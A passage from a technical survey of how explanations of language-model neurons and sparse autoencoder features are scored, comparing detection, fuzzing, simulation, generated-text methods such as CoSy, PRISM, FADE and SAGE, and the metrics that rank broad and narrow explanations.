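An explanation that is too broad should lose points on inactive passages that it wrongly covers, but a random sample seldom contains any. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test has 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones. The explanation "the word 'stop'" applies to every active passage and probably to none of the random ones, so it scores about 100% accuracy, as high as the correct explanation. If the inactive passages all contain "stop" in other phrases, its accuracy falls to 50%, the level expected by chance.

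Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own tests. Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, and a random passage is unlikely to contain the token that matters. Without that token, the test can't distinguish a feature that responds to a word from one that responds to the word only in a particular context. The problem grows as researchers train larger SAEs with more specific features.

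Vision researchers have met the same difficulty. Hoang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to golden retrievers and a wrong explanation, "pembroke" (a breed of corgi). If the comparison images show other animals but no dogs, both explanations will probably look good. Their solution is to test against sibling concepts, meaning other members of the same category. A language model lists the siblings of the proposed concept and writes captions for pictures of the concept and of its siblings, and an image generator turns the captions into pictures. The score is the fraction of pairs in which the picture of the concept activates the neuron more than the picture of a sibling:

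$$s(c) = \frac{1}{|E_c|\,|E_{\bar c}|}\sum_{x_1 \in E_c}\sum_{x_2 \in E_{\bar c}} \mathbf{1}[f(x_1) > f(x_2)]$$

where $E_c$ contains the pictures of the concept, $E_{\bar c}$ those of its siblings, and $f$ is the neuron's activation.

Siblings also work for text, but they catch only some of the errors an explanation can contain. Other American towns would be a good test of "college towns". For the "stop" feature, siblings such as "halt" and "quit" would test whether the explanation names the right word, but not whether it includes the need for "don't". Text also requires negatives that keep the word and change its context. EleutherAI suggested making both kinds from active passages, either by swapping the active token for an inactive synonym or by having a language model rewrite the context. Each edited passage must then be run through the network to confirm that the unit is inactive on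 it.

Close negatives for an SAE feature can also come from neighbouring features, which have similar directions. Neighbouring features tend to have related meanings, so passages that activate one make hard test items for another. EleutherAI tried this but put the results in an appendix, because two neighbouring features can be active on the same passage and the method didn't properly account for that. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which a significant fraction of explanations were not specific enough to distinguish similar features.

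*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) bases its evaluation on close negatives, which are inactive sentences selected by similarity so that a broad explanation is likely to apply to some of them by mistake. The paper reports that this falsifies explanations more effectively and exposes biases in existing explanation methods, which tend to produce overly broad explanations and ignore features with several meanings. It also proposes explanations made of separate components and an explainer that refines explanations step by step, and finds that both improve quality. The paper studies SAE features, but how negatives are selected should matter at least as much for neurons, which more often have several meanings.

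Hard negatives make the score harder to interpret as an absolute number. Accuracy on passages chosen to be confusing doesn't estimate how often the explanation would be wrong in ordinary text, where such passages may be rare. Accuracy also depends on how hard the negatives are, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 could reflect a worse explanation or harder negatives. Reporting accuracy separately for random and hard negatives avoids mixing the two kinds of result.

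### Neurons against SAE features

Paulo and colleagues ran detection and fuzzing on raw neurons too. Since neurons are rarely silent, they counted a neuron as active only where it was among the 32 (or 256) most active at that token. The median scores were:

| Units | Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing | Gemma 2 9B, detection | Llama 3.1 8B, fuzzing | Llama 3.1 8B, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
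| Neurons, 32 most active | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, 256 most active | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Explanations assigned at random scored 0.51 on both tests. Explanations of features from an SAE with random weights scored 0.55 and 0.54, about the same as explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Trained explainers and simulators

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported much more favourable results for the same model's neurons. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, for about $0.046 per neuron. Their method relies on generating many candidate explanations and keeping the best. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and the rejected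 candidates included "mentions of stability, reliability".

Choi and colleagues trained a small simulator because scoring dozens of candidate explanations for every neuron with a large prompted one would have cost too much. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to take an explanation and a text and predict the neuron's activation, from 0 to 10, at each token. The fine-tuned model needs no instructions or worked examples, so its prompt is short. They trained in two stages because a good simulator has to be trained on accurate explanations, and nobody had enough of them. They trained the first simulator on randomly chosen candidates, used it to rank the candidates for a new set of neurons, and then trained the second simulator on the highest-ranked ones.

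They trained the explainer in a similar way. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, the simulator picked the best, and GPT-4o-mini learned to produce explanations like those. For the final database, the trained explainer wrote 25 candidates for each neuron and sign. More candidates always helped, but the gains shrank quickly.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic explanations scored 0.61 on average and those of a human expert scored 0.55. The expert was one of the paper's authors, chosen from four people for having the highest scores, and could revise each explanation against the simulator. But the expert tried only about three versions per neuron, while the automatic method had 25. The trained simulator might also have worked better with the style of machine-written explanations because it was trained on them. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison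 with Llama 3.1 70B as an ordinary prompted simulator, and the automatic explanations still scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34.

The neurons of Llama 3.1 8B appear nearly inexplicable in Paulo and colleagues' study but well explained in Choi and colleagues'. Little of the gap comes from the difference in scales, where chance is 0.5 for accuracy and about 0 for correlation. The choice of passages probably matters more. Choi and colleagues scored each explanation on the 20 most activating passages and five random ones, whereas Paulo and colleagues spread their active passages evenly over the whole activation range. The best of 25 explanations will also score higher than a single attempt. Most likely, a Llama neuron's strongest activations often have a describable pattern and its ordinary ones mostly don't. Choi and colleagues say that their descriptions don't represent a neuron's full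 behaviour, and they mention "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

Transluce has continued this work with another simulator, listed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and dated December 2025.

### Explainers that start from the feature's direction

Two explainers from 2026 use no example texts. Each adds an SAE feature's direction to a language model's internal activations and has that model describe the direction's meaning. Both are trained on existing explanations from Neuronpedia. Neither is evaluated by simulation, detection or fuzzing, and the measures used instead reward different things.

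In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add a second training phase based on activations. The explainer proposes several explanations of a feature, another language model writes texts to fit each one, and the target model processes those texts. An explanation's reward is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Training pushes the explainer towards the explanation with the highest reward and away from plausible ones whose texts activate the feature less.

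The main measure used by He and colleagues, generative accuracy, is the share of texts written from an explanation that activate the feature. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, SAEExplainer reached 46%, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for Neuronpedia's default explanations. They also measured how well explanations reflect the feature's effect on the output and how well they capture the inputs that activate it. On the latter, SAEExplainer scored 77%, level with GPT-5.

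The gain in generative accuracy is real but unsurprising, because the training reward is so close to the measure. The reward depends only on the best text, so an explanation that names one strong trigger and omits everything else gets full credit. One SAEExplainer explanation lists specific libraries and file names from the Dart programming language. A text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, above the feature's listed maximum of 80.6, while a text written from Neuronpedia's vaguer "coding syntax" explanation produced no activation. The SAEExplainer explanation describes something that activates the feature, but showing how much it leaves out would require a detection test on passages from the whole activation range.

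*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, in which a language model judges whether each new explanation agrees with the one on Neuronpedia. Explanations from the best version, based on a 27-billion-parameter model, agreed for 52% of test features of the same standard as its training data. For a version based on a 1-billion-parameter model, the figure was only about 4% to 6% in its latest layer. Meng and colleagues note that agreement doesn't establish correctness, since the Neuronpedia explanations are also inferred from examples. An explanation that improved on its reference would count as a failure. They also kept only features whose references looked coherent, specific and well supported, so the results provide little evidence about features that are hard to explain.

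### What the scorer contributes

Every score in this family measures the explanation and the scorer together. A weak scorer lowers the score of a correct explanation because it misreads the explanation or the passage. Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations of SAE features to three scorers:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
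| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Replacing Llama 70B with Claude improved simulation but not fuzzing or detection, which suggests that a mid-sized model of 2024 was already good enough for the yes-or-no questions used in those two methods. In the original OpenAI experiments, larger simulators also did better, but they didn't reach human performance. A low simulation score from an older model may therefore be partly due to a weak simulator, and the average of 0.15 for GPT-2 XL shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of its neurons.

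A scorer can also raise the score by using information that isn't in the explanation. A simulator trained on thousands of neurons can learn which tokens tend to activate neurons in general, or which activation patterns usually go with a certain style of description. Choi and colleagues warn that their simulator may have learned associations that no human reader would recognise, and might then give higher scores to explanations that are less useful to people. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's stored passages without any explanations, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with explanations.

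These effects are large enough to spoil comparisons between papers that use different scorers. Changing the scorer affects the ranking of explanations less than their absolute scores. EleutherAI found that scores from scorers of different sizes were correlated, and suggested fitting a calibration curve between them. When Choi and colleagues switched from the trained simulator to the prompted one, the average score of the same automatic explanations fell from 0.61 to 0.38, but their lead over the human expert's explanations only narrowed from 0.06 to 0.04.

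## Scoring by writing new text from the explanation

In simulation, detection and fuzzing, a scorer judges existing text. Evaluators can instead use a generative model to produce new inputs that fit the explanation, then measure whether those inputs activate the unit, without first having to find labelled examples. Avrahamy and colleagues' test passages and the training reward in SAEExplainer both work this way. For image neurons, the best-known version is CoSy.

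### CoSy

*CoSy*, short for Concept Synthesis, scores an explanation in three steps.

1. A text-to-image model turns the explanation into a set of pictures, 50 in most of the experiments.
2. The network under study processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs. If a neuron produces a grid of activations, the mean over the grid gives one number per picture.
3. A formula compares the activations on the two sets.

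There are two formulas. Let $A_0$ contain the activations on $n$ control pictures and $A_1$ those on $m$ generated pictures. The first formula is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the share of control-generated pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n\,m}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

The second is the mean activation difference (MAD), in units of the control activations' standard deviation:

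$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{a \in A_0}(a-\bar a)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the means of the two sets. For example, if the control activations are 0, 1 and 3 and the generated ones are 2 and 5, the generated picture wins five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The means are 1.33 and 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.53, so the MAD is 1.42. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, while MAD also rewards a large gap.

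Each neuron in the output layer of an image classifier stands for a category such as "coffee mug", so its correct explanation is known. For 50 such neurons in each of four networks, the true category name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. The generated pictures activated these neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same category did, but the two distributions of activations mostly overlapped. Generated pictures therefore seem to be a fair substitute for real ones, at least when the concept is an everyday object.

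Generated images work less well for testing abstract explanations. MILAN, one of the explanation methods *CoSy* compares, had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65 and tended to produce explanations like "white areas" or "similar patterns". A text-to-image model has trouble drawing these, which may partly explain the low scores. *CoSy* argues that an explanation should be understandable to people anyway, which is a reasonable response for "similar patterns" but less so for "white areas". *LINE* still uses *CoSy* as a benchmark for image neurons.

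### From pictures to sentences

The text version is older. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 write ten sentences related to an explanation and ten unrelated ones. Their score is the difference between the unit's mean activations on the two groups, measured in standard deviations of its activation over a corpus. To test the score, they built 54 artificial units with known correct explanations, such as "related to math". Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates gave the correct explanation for 88% of these units, compared with 75% without the scoring step. Real neurons are harder to explain because few respond to only one topic.

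*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* adapts CoSy itself to language models. PRISM first writes five explanations of each unit. It takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by mean activation, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. The scoring then follows CoSy's three steps:

1. Gemini writes ten texts for each explanation, each up to 512 tokens long.
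2. The model under study processes these and 1,000 control texts from Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written articles, stories and textbook passages. The mean over the tokens gives one activation per text.
3. AUC and MAD compare the two sets, with the same formulas as for pictures.

The experiments covered an early, a middle and a late layer of four models, with 20 random units from each layer. The units were MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL (layers 0, 20 and 40) and Llama 3.1 8B (layers 0, 20 and 30), and SAE features in GPT-2 Small (layers 0, 5 and 10) and Gemma 2 (layers 0, 10 and 20). The table gives the average AUC, with the average MAD in brackets. "Output-Centric" is a rival method whose explanations also draw on the unit's effect on the output.

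| Explanations | GPT-2 XL, neurons | Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | GPT-2 Small, SAE features | Gemma 2, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 (2.98) | 0.71 (1.24) | 0.57 (6.01) | 0.54 (5.26) |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 (1.24) | 0.52 (0.09) | 0.51 (1.31) | 0.43 (2.98) |
| GPT-4 explanations from Bills and colleagues | 0.64 (1.19) | – | – | – |
| Output-Centric | – | 0.55 (0.70) | 0.57 (2.09) | 0.58 (12.24) |

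Two checks on GPT-2 XL help in interpreting the first row. The first replaced the strongly activating excerpts with random sentences, so Gemini had to describe clusters with nothing in common. The best of the five resulting explanations had an average AUC of 0.68, and the average over all five was 0.54. The second used other neurons' explanations, as in the earlier test. The best of five scored 0.65, and the average was 0.52. Only the averages over all five are almost random, although *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* describes the AUCs in both checks that way. Picking the best of five noisy scores raises the result even when all five explanations are wrong, so the 0.85 should be compared with about 0.65, not 0.5.

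The gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is still large, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, so PRISM's explanations do contain information about these neurons. But GPT-4's single explanations scored 0.64 and PRISM's averaged 0.65, so a typical PRISM explanation was no better than the older kind, and PRISM's lead comes from having five attempts. For Llama, the best of five reached only 0.71, and without a shuffled baseline for that model it is hard to tell how much of that score reflects information about the neurons.

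The average AUC for SAE features is 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Ties may partly explain this. An SAE feature is often exactly zero throughout both a generated text and a control text, and the AUC formula as written counts such a tie as a loss, while the version that Oikarinen and colleagues use gives half a point. MAD can instead be too high, because when nearly all control activations are zero, the standard deviation in the denominator is tiny and a few features can have enormous scores. The Output-Centric MAD for Gemma 2 is 12.24, with a standard deviation of 40.16. The evidence for PRISM's conclusion that neurons are easier to interpret than SAE features is therefore weak, and the conclusion conflicts with Paulo and colleagues' detection and fuzzing results.

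### What can go wrong with generated text

Text generated from an explanation may discuss the concept without containing examples of it, whereas a picture generated from "dog" shows a dog. For example, a model given "past-tense verbs" may write an essay about them in the present tense. PRISM's prompt makes this more likely because it requests texts that "should include" the explanation. Given "college towns", a model could easily write about student life and rising rents without naming a town, and a neuron active on "Corvallis" would stay inactive. A better prompt can reduce the problem. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) specifies in its prompt that the concept need not appear explicitly, and includes examples that make clear that texts for "German language" should be in German.

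A wrong explanation can also score well if the texts generated from it happen to contain words that activate the neuron. For example, if a neuron responds to the word "lock" in any sense and the explanation is "thread synchronisation in code", the generated texts would often mention locks and so activate the neuron.

Generated texts may also lack the context that the unit needs. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) generated test texts from examples instead of explanations. They gave a language model 15 snippets on which an SAE feature was active, each with ten tokens on either side of the active one, and had it write ten similar texts. Many features were inactive on their own snippets without the rest of the passage. The study excluded these features and those too rare to supply 15 snippets, which together made up 79% of features in the largest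 SAE. Generated texts are probably a poor test of many of the excluded features, and tests that vary text further back in the passage are a better way to study them.

Even without those features, some of the rest were often inactive on generated texts that looked right. Of 1,347 features with high automatic interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the generated texts. People compared generated texts with the original snippets without knowing which texts had activated the feature. They rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate it indistinguishable from the snippets, against 83% of those that did activate it. A low score for an SAE feature can therefore mean that the feature is active on some examples of a concept but not on others that readers can't tell apart from them. Tian and colleagues consider this mainly a problem of SAEs, which are learned approximations of a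 model. A neuron is part of the model, so they see a test with generated text as a cleaner check on its explanation.

Averaging over tokens also makes the test less sensitive. CoSy averages over a picture, but its best prompts for object categories ask for a close-up, in which the object fills much of the frame. A long text has no real equivalent of a close-up, so brief activations, such as those on the names of towns, barely raise the mean. PRISM also selects its excerpts by mean activation, so it may favour explanations of broad topics that activate the neuron weakly on many tokens.

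Style is another possible source of error. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that SAE features can pick out cues typical of machine-written text, and that these cues make strong classifiers. A unit that responds to such a cue would be more active on generated text than on human-written controls, regardless of the explanation. PRISM's machine-written controls reduce this risk, though a different model wrote them. Asking the same model for texts that *don't* contain the concept would match the style, but Puri and colleagues reject this because telling a model to avoid something can bias what it writes. Singh and colleagues give a similar warning about badly written negative texts. A simple alternative is to use the texts generated for other units' explanations as controls, since they have the same style and the model wrote them without being told to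 avoid anything.

### Why explanations that are too narrow do well

The control texts have no labels, and some of them probably contain the concept by chance. Suppose a neuron is active on the names of all towns and cities, and 20 of the 1,000 control texts contain one. If the explanation is "towns and cities", those 20 controls fit it, so the formula shouldn't penalise the explanation because the neuron is active on them. AUC and MAD hardly penalise it. If every generated text activates the neuron about as strongly as those 20 controls, its activation is higher than that of the other 980 controls and about half of the 20, which gives an AUC of 0.99.

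Suppose the explanation is "towns in Oregon". Texts about towns in Oregon activate the neuron just as strongly, the controls are the same, and the AUC is again 0.99. Most of the 20 active controls are now evidence against the explanation, because they mention towns elsewhere. The formula can't lower this explanation's score for those controls without also lowering the correct explanation's score. Oikarinen and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of scoring with generated data. Such scoring measures precision, and the formulas that can handle unlabelled controls fail the paper's formal missing-labels test.

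A narrow explanation can even score higher than a broader one, because it gives the generator more specific instructions. He and colleagues trained an explainer with activations on generated text as a reward, and its explanation of one SAE feature became more specific as the success rate rose. After ordinary training, the explanation was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature. After one round of training on the reward, it was about shipbuilding and naval history, and the success rate was 80%. After two rounds, it covered the construction, commissioning, cancellation and eventual fate of warships, mainly British ones, and the success rate was 100%. The last explanation might be exactly right, but the success rate would be the same if the feature were also active on French and American warships.

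The remedy is to pair generated text with labelled natural text. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on natural text, as Huang and colleagues do. They also suggest having a model label every text, including the controls, so that one score can cover both generated and natural texts.

### FADE

FADE pairs the two kinds of text and reports four separate measures.

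**Clarity** tests an explanation on generated text. GPT-4o-mini receives 15 requests for texts that fit the explanation, and the neuron's activations on these texts are compared with its activations on control sentences from the Pile. The score is $|2\,\text{AUC}-1|$, which is 0 when the two groups are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate completely. An AUC of 0.75 gives a clarity of 0.5. Because of the absolute value, an explanation also scores well if its concept reliably lowers the activation, which matters for neurons with meaningful negative values.

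**Responsiveness** applies the same formula to natural text. FADE draws 500 sentences from the Pile, 50 from the most strongly activating sentences and the rest from across the activation range. GPT-4o-mini rates how clearly each sentence expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. FADE discards sentences rated 1 because that rating is unreliable. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on only 45% of those sentences, compared with 93% of sentences rated 0.

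**Purity** uses the same rated sentences to check whether strong activations occur only on the concept. It moves a cut-off through the activations and computes

$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of sentences above cut-off $j$ that express the concept and $r_j$ is the share of concept sentences that lie above it. Thus $p_j$ is recall and $r_j$ is precision, although Puri and colleagues use the two names the other way round. A neuron active on college towns and Python comments would have low purity for "college towns", even if every college town activated it.

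**Faithfulness** measures how much changing the unit's activation can increase the concept's presence in the model's output. FADE multiplies the activation by factors between −50 and 50 while the model continues a text, and GPT-4o-mini rates how often the concept appears. The score is the largest increase over the rate with the unit switched off, divided by the largest possible increase. FADE runs this test only if clarity and responsiveness are both at least 0.5.

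Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 random units from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, or from an SAE on that layer. They wrote explanations from strongly activating sentences and compared some of these explanations with Neuronpedia's.

| Units and explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, new explanations | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
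| SAE with 16,000 features, new explanations | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, new explanations | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Neurons did better on clarity, and features of the smaller SAE did better on responsiveness and purity. This may help explain why neurons scored higher under PRISM, which uses only generated text, while SAE features scored higher under detection and fuzzing, which use only natural text. An SAE feature tends to respond to something specific, so texts generated from a slightly vague explanation don't activate it. One feature was active on the phrase "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt", and clarity was low because texts about belts didn't activate it. Responsiveness and purity were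 still high, probably because few of the other sampled sentences mentioned a belt.

Generated text therefore tends to expose explanations that are too broad, while natural text can expose ones that are too narrow. This difference is a better reason to use both than any single number in the table. It is also a reason to report the measures separately, since an average would make the "belt" explanation look merely mediocre.

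FADE results also suggest that a high simulation score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Puri and colleagues took Choi and colleagues' explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and selected the 10% with the best simulation scores. These had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and lower purity. New explanations of the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. This is probably because Choi and colleagues' explainer learned from explanations chosen for their simulation scores, which are higher when an explanation describes the strongest activations well.

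FADE has a serious limitation for neurons that depend on distant context. It splits the Pile into single sentences, so neither the natural test texts nor the examples used to write the new explanations contain anything from earlier in a document. It also instructs the explainer to ignore the broader sentence context unless "absolutely necessary". A neuron that depends on the previous paragraph will either look inactive or receive an explanation of what it does within one sentence.

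### SAGE

The methods so far use generated text to score a finished explanation or to train the explainer. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to revise the explanation of an individual SAE feature, much as an experimenter revises a hypothesis. SAGE is an agent, meaning a language model that works through several steps and acts on the results. GPT-5 plays all of its roles.

The agent starts from the ten texts that most activate the feature and writes four hypotheses. For each one it writes a test text, runs the text through the model and looks at the activations. It then chooses one of four actions:

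- *accept* the hypothesis if the activations match the prediction
- *reject* it if repeated tests fail
- *refine* it if the match is partial, and write a new test for the new version
- *refute* the prediction, which despite the name means keeping the hypothesis and trying a different test text to find out why the first one failed

When every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or the agent runs out of turns, it combines the accepted ones into a final explanation. This explanation can include several hypotheses if the feature has several meanings.

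The most useful test sentences are often those that fail to activate the feature. Neuronpedia explained one feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". For another feature, about locks in multithreaded code, it tested "He turned the lock on the door" and confirmed that ordinary uses of the word had no effect. SAGE designs these close negatives for the particular explanation in doubt, and random text rarely contains them.

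Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia explanations, also written by GPT-5, on four layers of each of three models. Generative accuracy was the share of texts written from the explanation that activated the feature at more than half of its highest activation in the ten starting texts. Predictive accuracy was a simulation score on held-out text with high, medium and low activations. Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia, and predictive accuracy was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, generative accuracy was 0.67 for SAGE and 0.12 for Neuronpedia.

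SAGE improves generative accuracy much more than predictive accuracy, but generative accuracy resembles the agent's own procedure. SAGE uses its turns to find out which texts activate the feature, and generative accuracy tests whether its explanation can be used to write more such texts. Predictive accuracy is the more independent check, and it didn't improve at all on one layer of Qwen3 4B. With only ten features per layer, though, differences between individual layers could easily be noise.

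Repeated testing can also make explanations too elaborate. According to one of SAGE's explanations, a feature responds to "amnesty" as a lower-case common noun but not to "Amnesty International". Another lists "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", and then the near misses it excludes. Both may be accurate, but they read partly as records of the tests SAGE happened to run. Detection on a broad sample of new text would show whether the exceptions hold.

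SAGE could in principle be a good tool for studying context, since its agent can keep a word fixed and change what comes before it. But the agent is instructed to use simple sentences of three to ten words in follow-up tests. These can distinguish "can't" from "won't", but they are too short to include a cue several sentences earlier.

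## Choosing the formula that turns predictions into a score

A formula combines the activations and concept labels of all the test tokens into one score, and the choice of formula can reverse the ranking of two explanations. The explanation "stop" got a high simulation score for the unit that is active on "stop" only after words such as "don't". Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, attribute the high score to the formula, which they say depends disproportionately on recall.

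### Two flawed explanations of one neuron

Suppose the test text has 1,000 tokens and a neuron is active on 10 of them, each a "stop" that follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because "stop" occurs 40 times in the text. Another explanation, "'stop' after 'don't'", is too narrow, because it covers only 6 of the 10 active tokens. Under each explanation, every token is a true positive (TP), false positive (FP), false negative (FN) or true negative (TN).

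| Group | "The word 'stop'" | "'Stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation applies, neuron active (TP) | 10 | 6 |
| Explanation applies, neuron inactive (FP) | 30 | 0 |
| Explanation doesn't apply, neuron active (FN) | 0 | 4 |
| Explanation doesn't apply, neuron inactive (TN) | 960 | 990 |

Most of the usual scores are simple functions of these four counts.

| Score | Formula | "The word 'stop'" | "'Stop' after 'don't'" |
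|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | $\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$ | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Precision | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$ | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| F1 | $\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$ | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| IoU | $\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$ | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | $\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$ | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| AUC | see below | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC | see below | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Pearson correlation | see below | 0.49 | 0.77 |

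Recall, balanced accuracy and AUC score the broad explanation higher, and the other five score the narrow one higher. The broad explanation makes 30 mistakes and the narrow one makes 4, but balanced accuracy calculates the share of correct answers separately for active and inactive tokens. The broad explanation's 30 mistakes are only 3% of the 990 inactive tokens, while the narrow one's 4 omissions are 40% of the 10 active ones. That weighting might suit someone who mainly wants to avoid missing an activation. But anyone who uses "the word 'stop'" to predict when the neuron activates will be wrong on three out of every four occurrences of the word.

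F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. It ranks explanations in the same order as IoU, since $F1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$.

AUC and AUPRC are useful when the labels are graded, for example when a scorer gives each token a probability. AUC is the fraction of pairs of one active and one inactive token in which the active token has the higher label, with ties counting as half. With yes-or-no labels, it equals balanced accuracy. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is FADE's purity measure with the roles of activation and label exchanged. As the cut-off moves down through the labels, each gain in recall is multiplied by the precision at that cut-off, and the score is the sum of these products. For the narrow explanation, the first cut-off gives a recall of 0.6 at a precision of 1. The second includes all 1,000 tokens, which adds the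 remaining 0.4 of recall at a precision of 0.01, for a total score of 0.604.

For two-valued activations and labels, the Pearson correlation used in simulation scoring simplifies to

$$r = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

With graded labels, correlation depends on the labels' values, while AUPRC depends only on their order. If a scorer gives 0.9 to the ten active tokens, 0.4 to the other thirty occurrences of "stop" and 0 to everything else, AUPRC is 1 and the correlation is 0.79.

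Some formulas also exist in a reversed form, which treats the activation as the prediction and the label as the truth. Reversing the roles swaps precision and recall, which is why papers use the two names differently. F1, IoU and correlation stay the same, but AUC changes. CoSy and PRISM use the version that ranks inputs by activation, which Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC. In the example, inverse AUC is 0.63 for the broad explanation and 0.998 for the narrow one, so it ranks them in the opposite order from ordinary AUC. A paper that reports an "AUC" therefore needs to specify which version it uses.

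### How top-and-random sampling hides the fault

Evaluators usually label only a sample of tokens, and adding the most activating texts to random ones ensures that the sample contains some activations. Atkinson and Feucht mention another purpose, which was to see how Bills and colleagues' method would perform if each neuron had only one meaning.

Suppose a sample contains the ten active tokens from the example and ten inactive ones chosen at random. Only 30 of the 990 inactive tokens are "stop", so there is a 73% chance that the sample contains none of them. In that case, "the word 'stop'" classifies all 20 tokens correctly, and its precision, F1 and correlation are all 1. The narrow explanation still misses four active tokens, so its F1 is 0.75 and its correlation 0.65. On the full text, the broad explanation had a correlation of 0.49 and the narrow one 0.77, so the sample reverses their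 ranking. F1 and correlation are both good at detecting broad explanations, but only if the sample includes tokens on which those explanations are wrong.

Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that OpenAI's scoring had rated very highly.

Detection tests have a related problem when scored by balanced accuracy, which gives active and inactive passages equal weight even though they are far from equally common in ordinary text. Plain accuracy does the same when a test has equal numbers of each. EleutherAI's first tests had 50 active and 20 inactive examples, and the group reported balanced accuracy to correct for the uneven numbers. Chen still used it to compare fuzzing runs in 2026.

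It is easy to convert such a result into precision on ordinary text. If $g$ is the share of texts on which the unit is active, $R$ the recall, and $S$ the share of inactive texts that the scorer correctly rejects, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{gR}{gR + (1-g)(1-S)}$$

If a unit is active on 0.1% of passages, an explanation that correctly classifies 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones has a precision of less than 1%. Even if a scorer correctly rejects all 100 passages in a random sample of inactive ones, its true error rate on inactive passages could still be as high as 3%, which would put precision at about 3%. This calculation applies only if the inactive passages are a random sample, not hard negatives.

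### Reweighting the sample

The standard fix is to weight each sampled token by the number of tokens it represents. In the sample of 20, each active token represents itself and each inactive one represents 99. The weighted number of false positives then averages 30, which is correct. But the F1 from a single sample can still be far from the true value of 0.40, because ten inactive tokens usually include either no "stop", which gives an F1 of 1, or one, which counts as 99 false positives and gives an F1 of 0.17.

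Sampling more inactive tokens would help. With 330 of them, each has a weight of 3, about ten will be "stop", and the estimated F1 is near 0.40. Sampling the likely mistakes more heavily takes fewer labels. Suppose a text search finds the 30 inactive occurrences of "stop". The evaluator labels ten of these (weight 3 each), ten of the other 960 inactive tokens (weight 96 each) and all ten active tokens. These 30 labels give the exact F1 for both explanations, 0.40 and 0.75.

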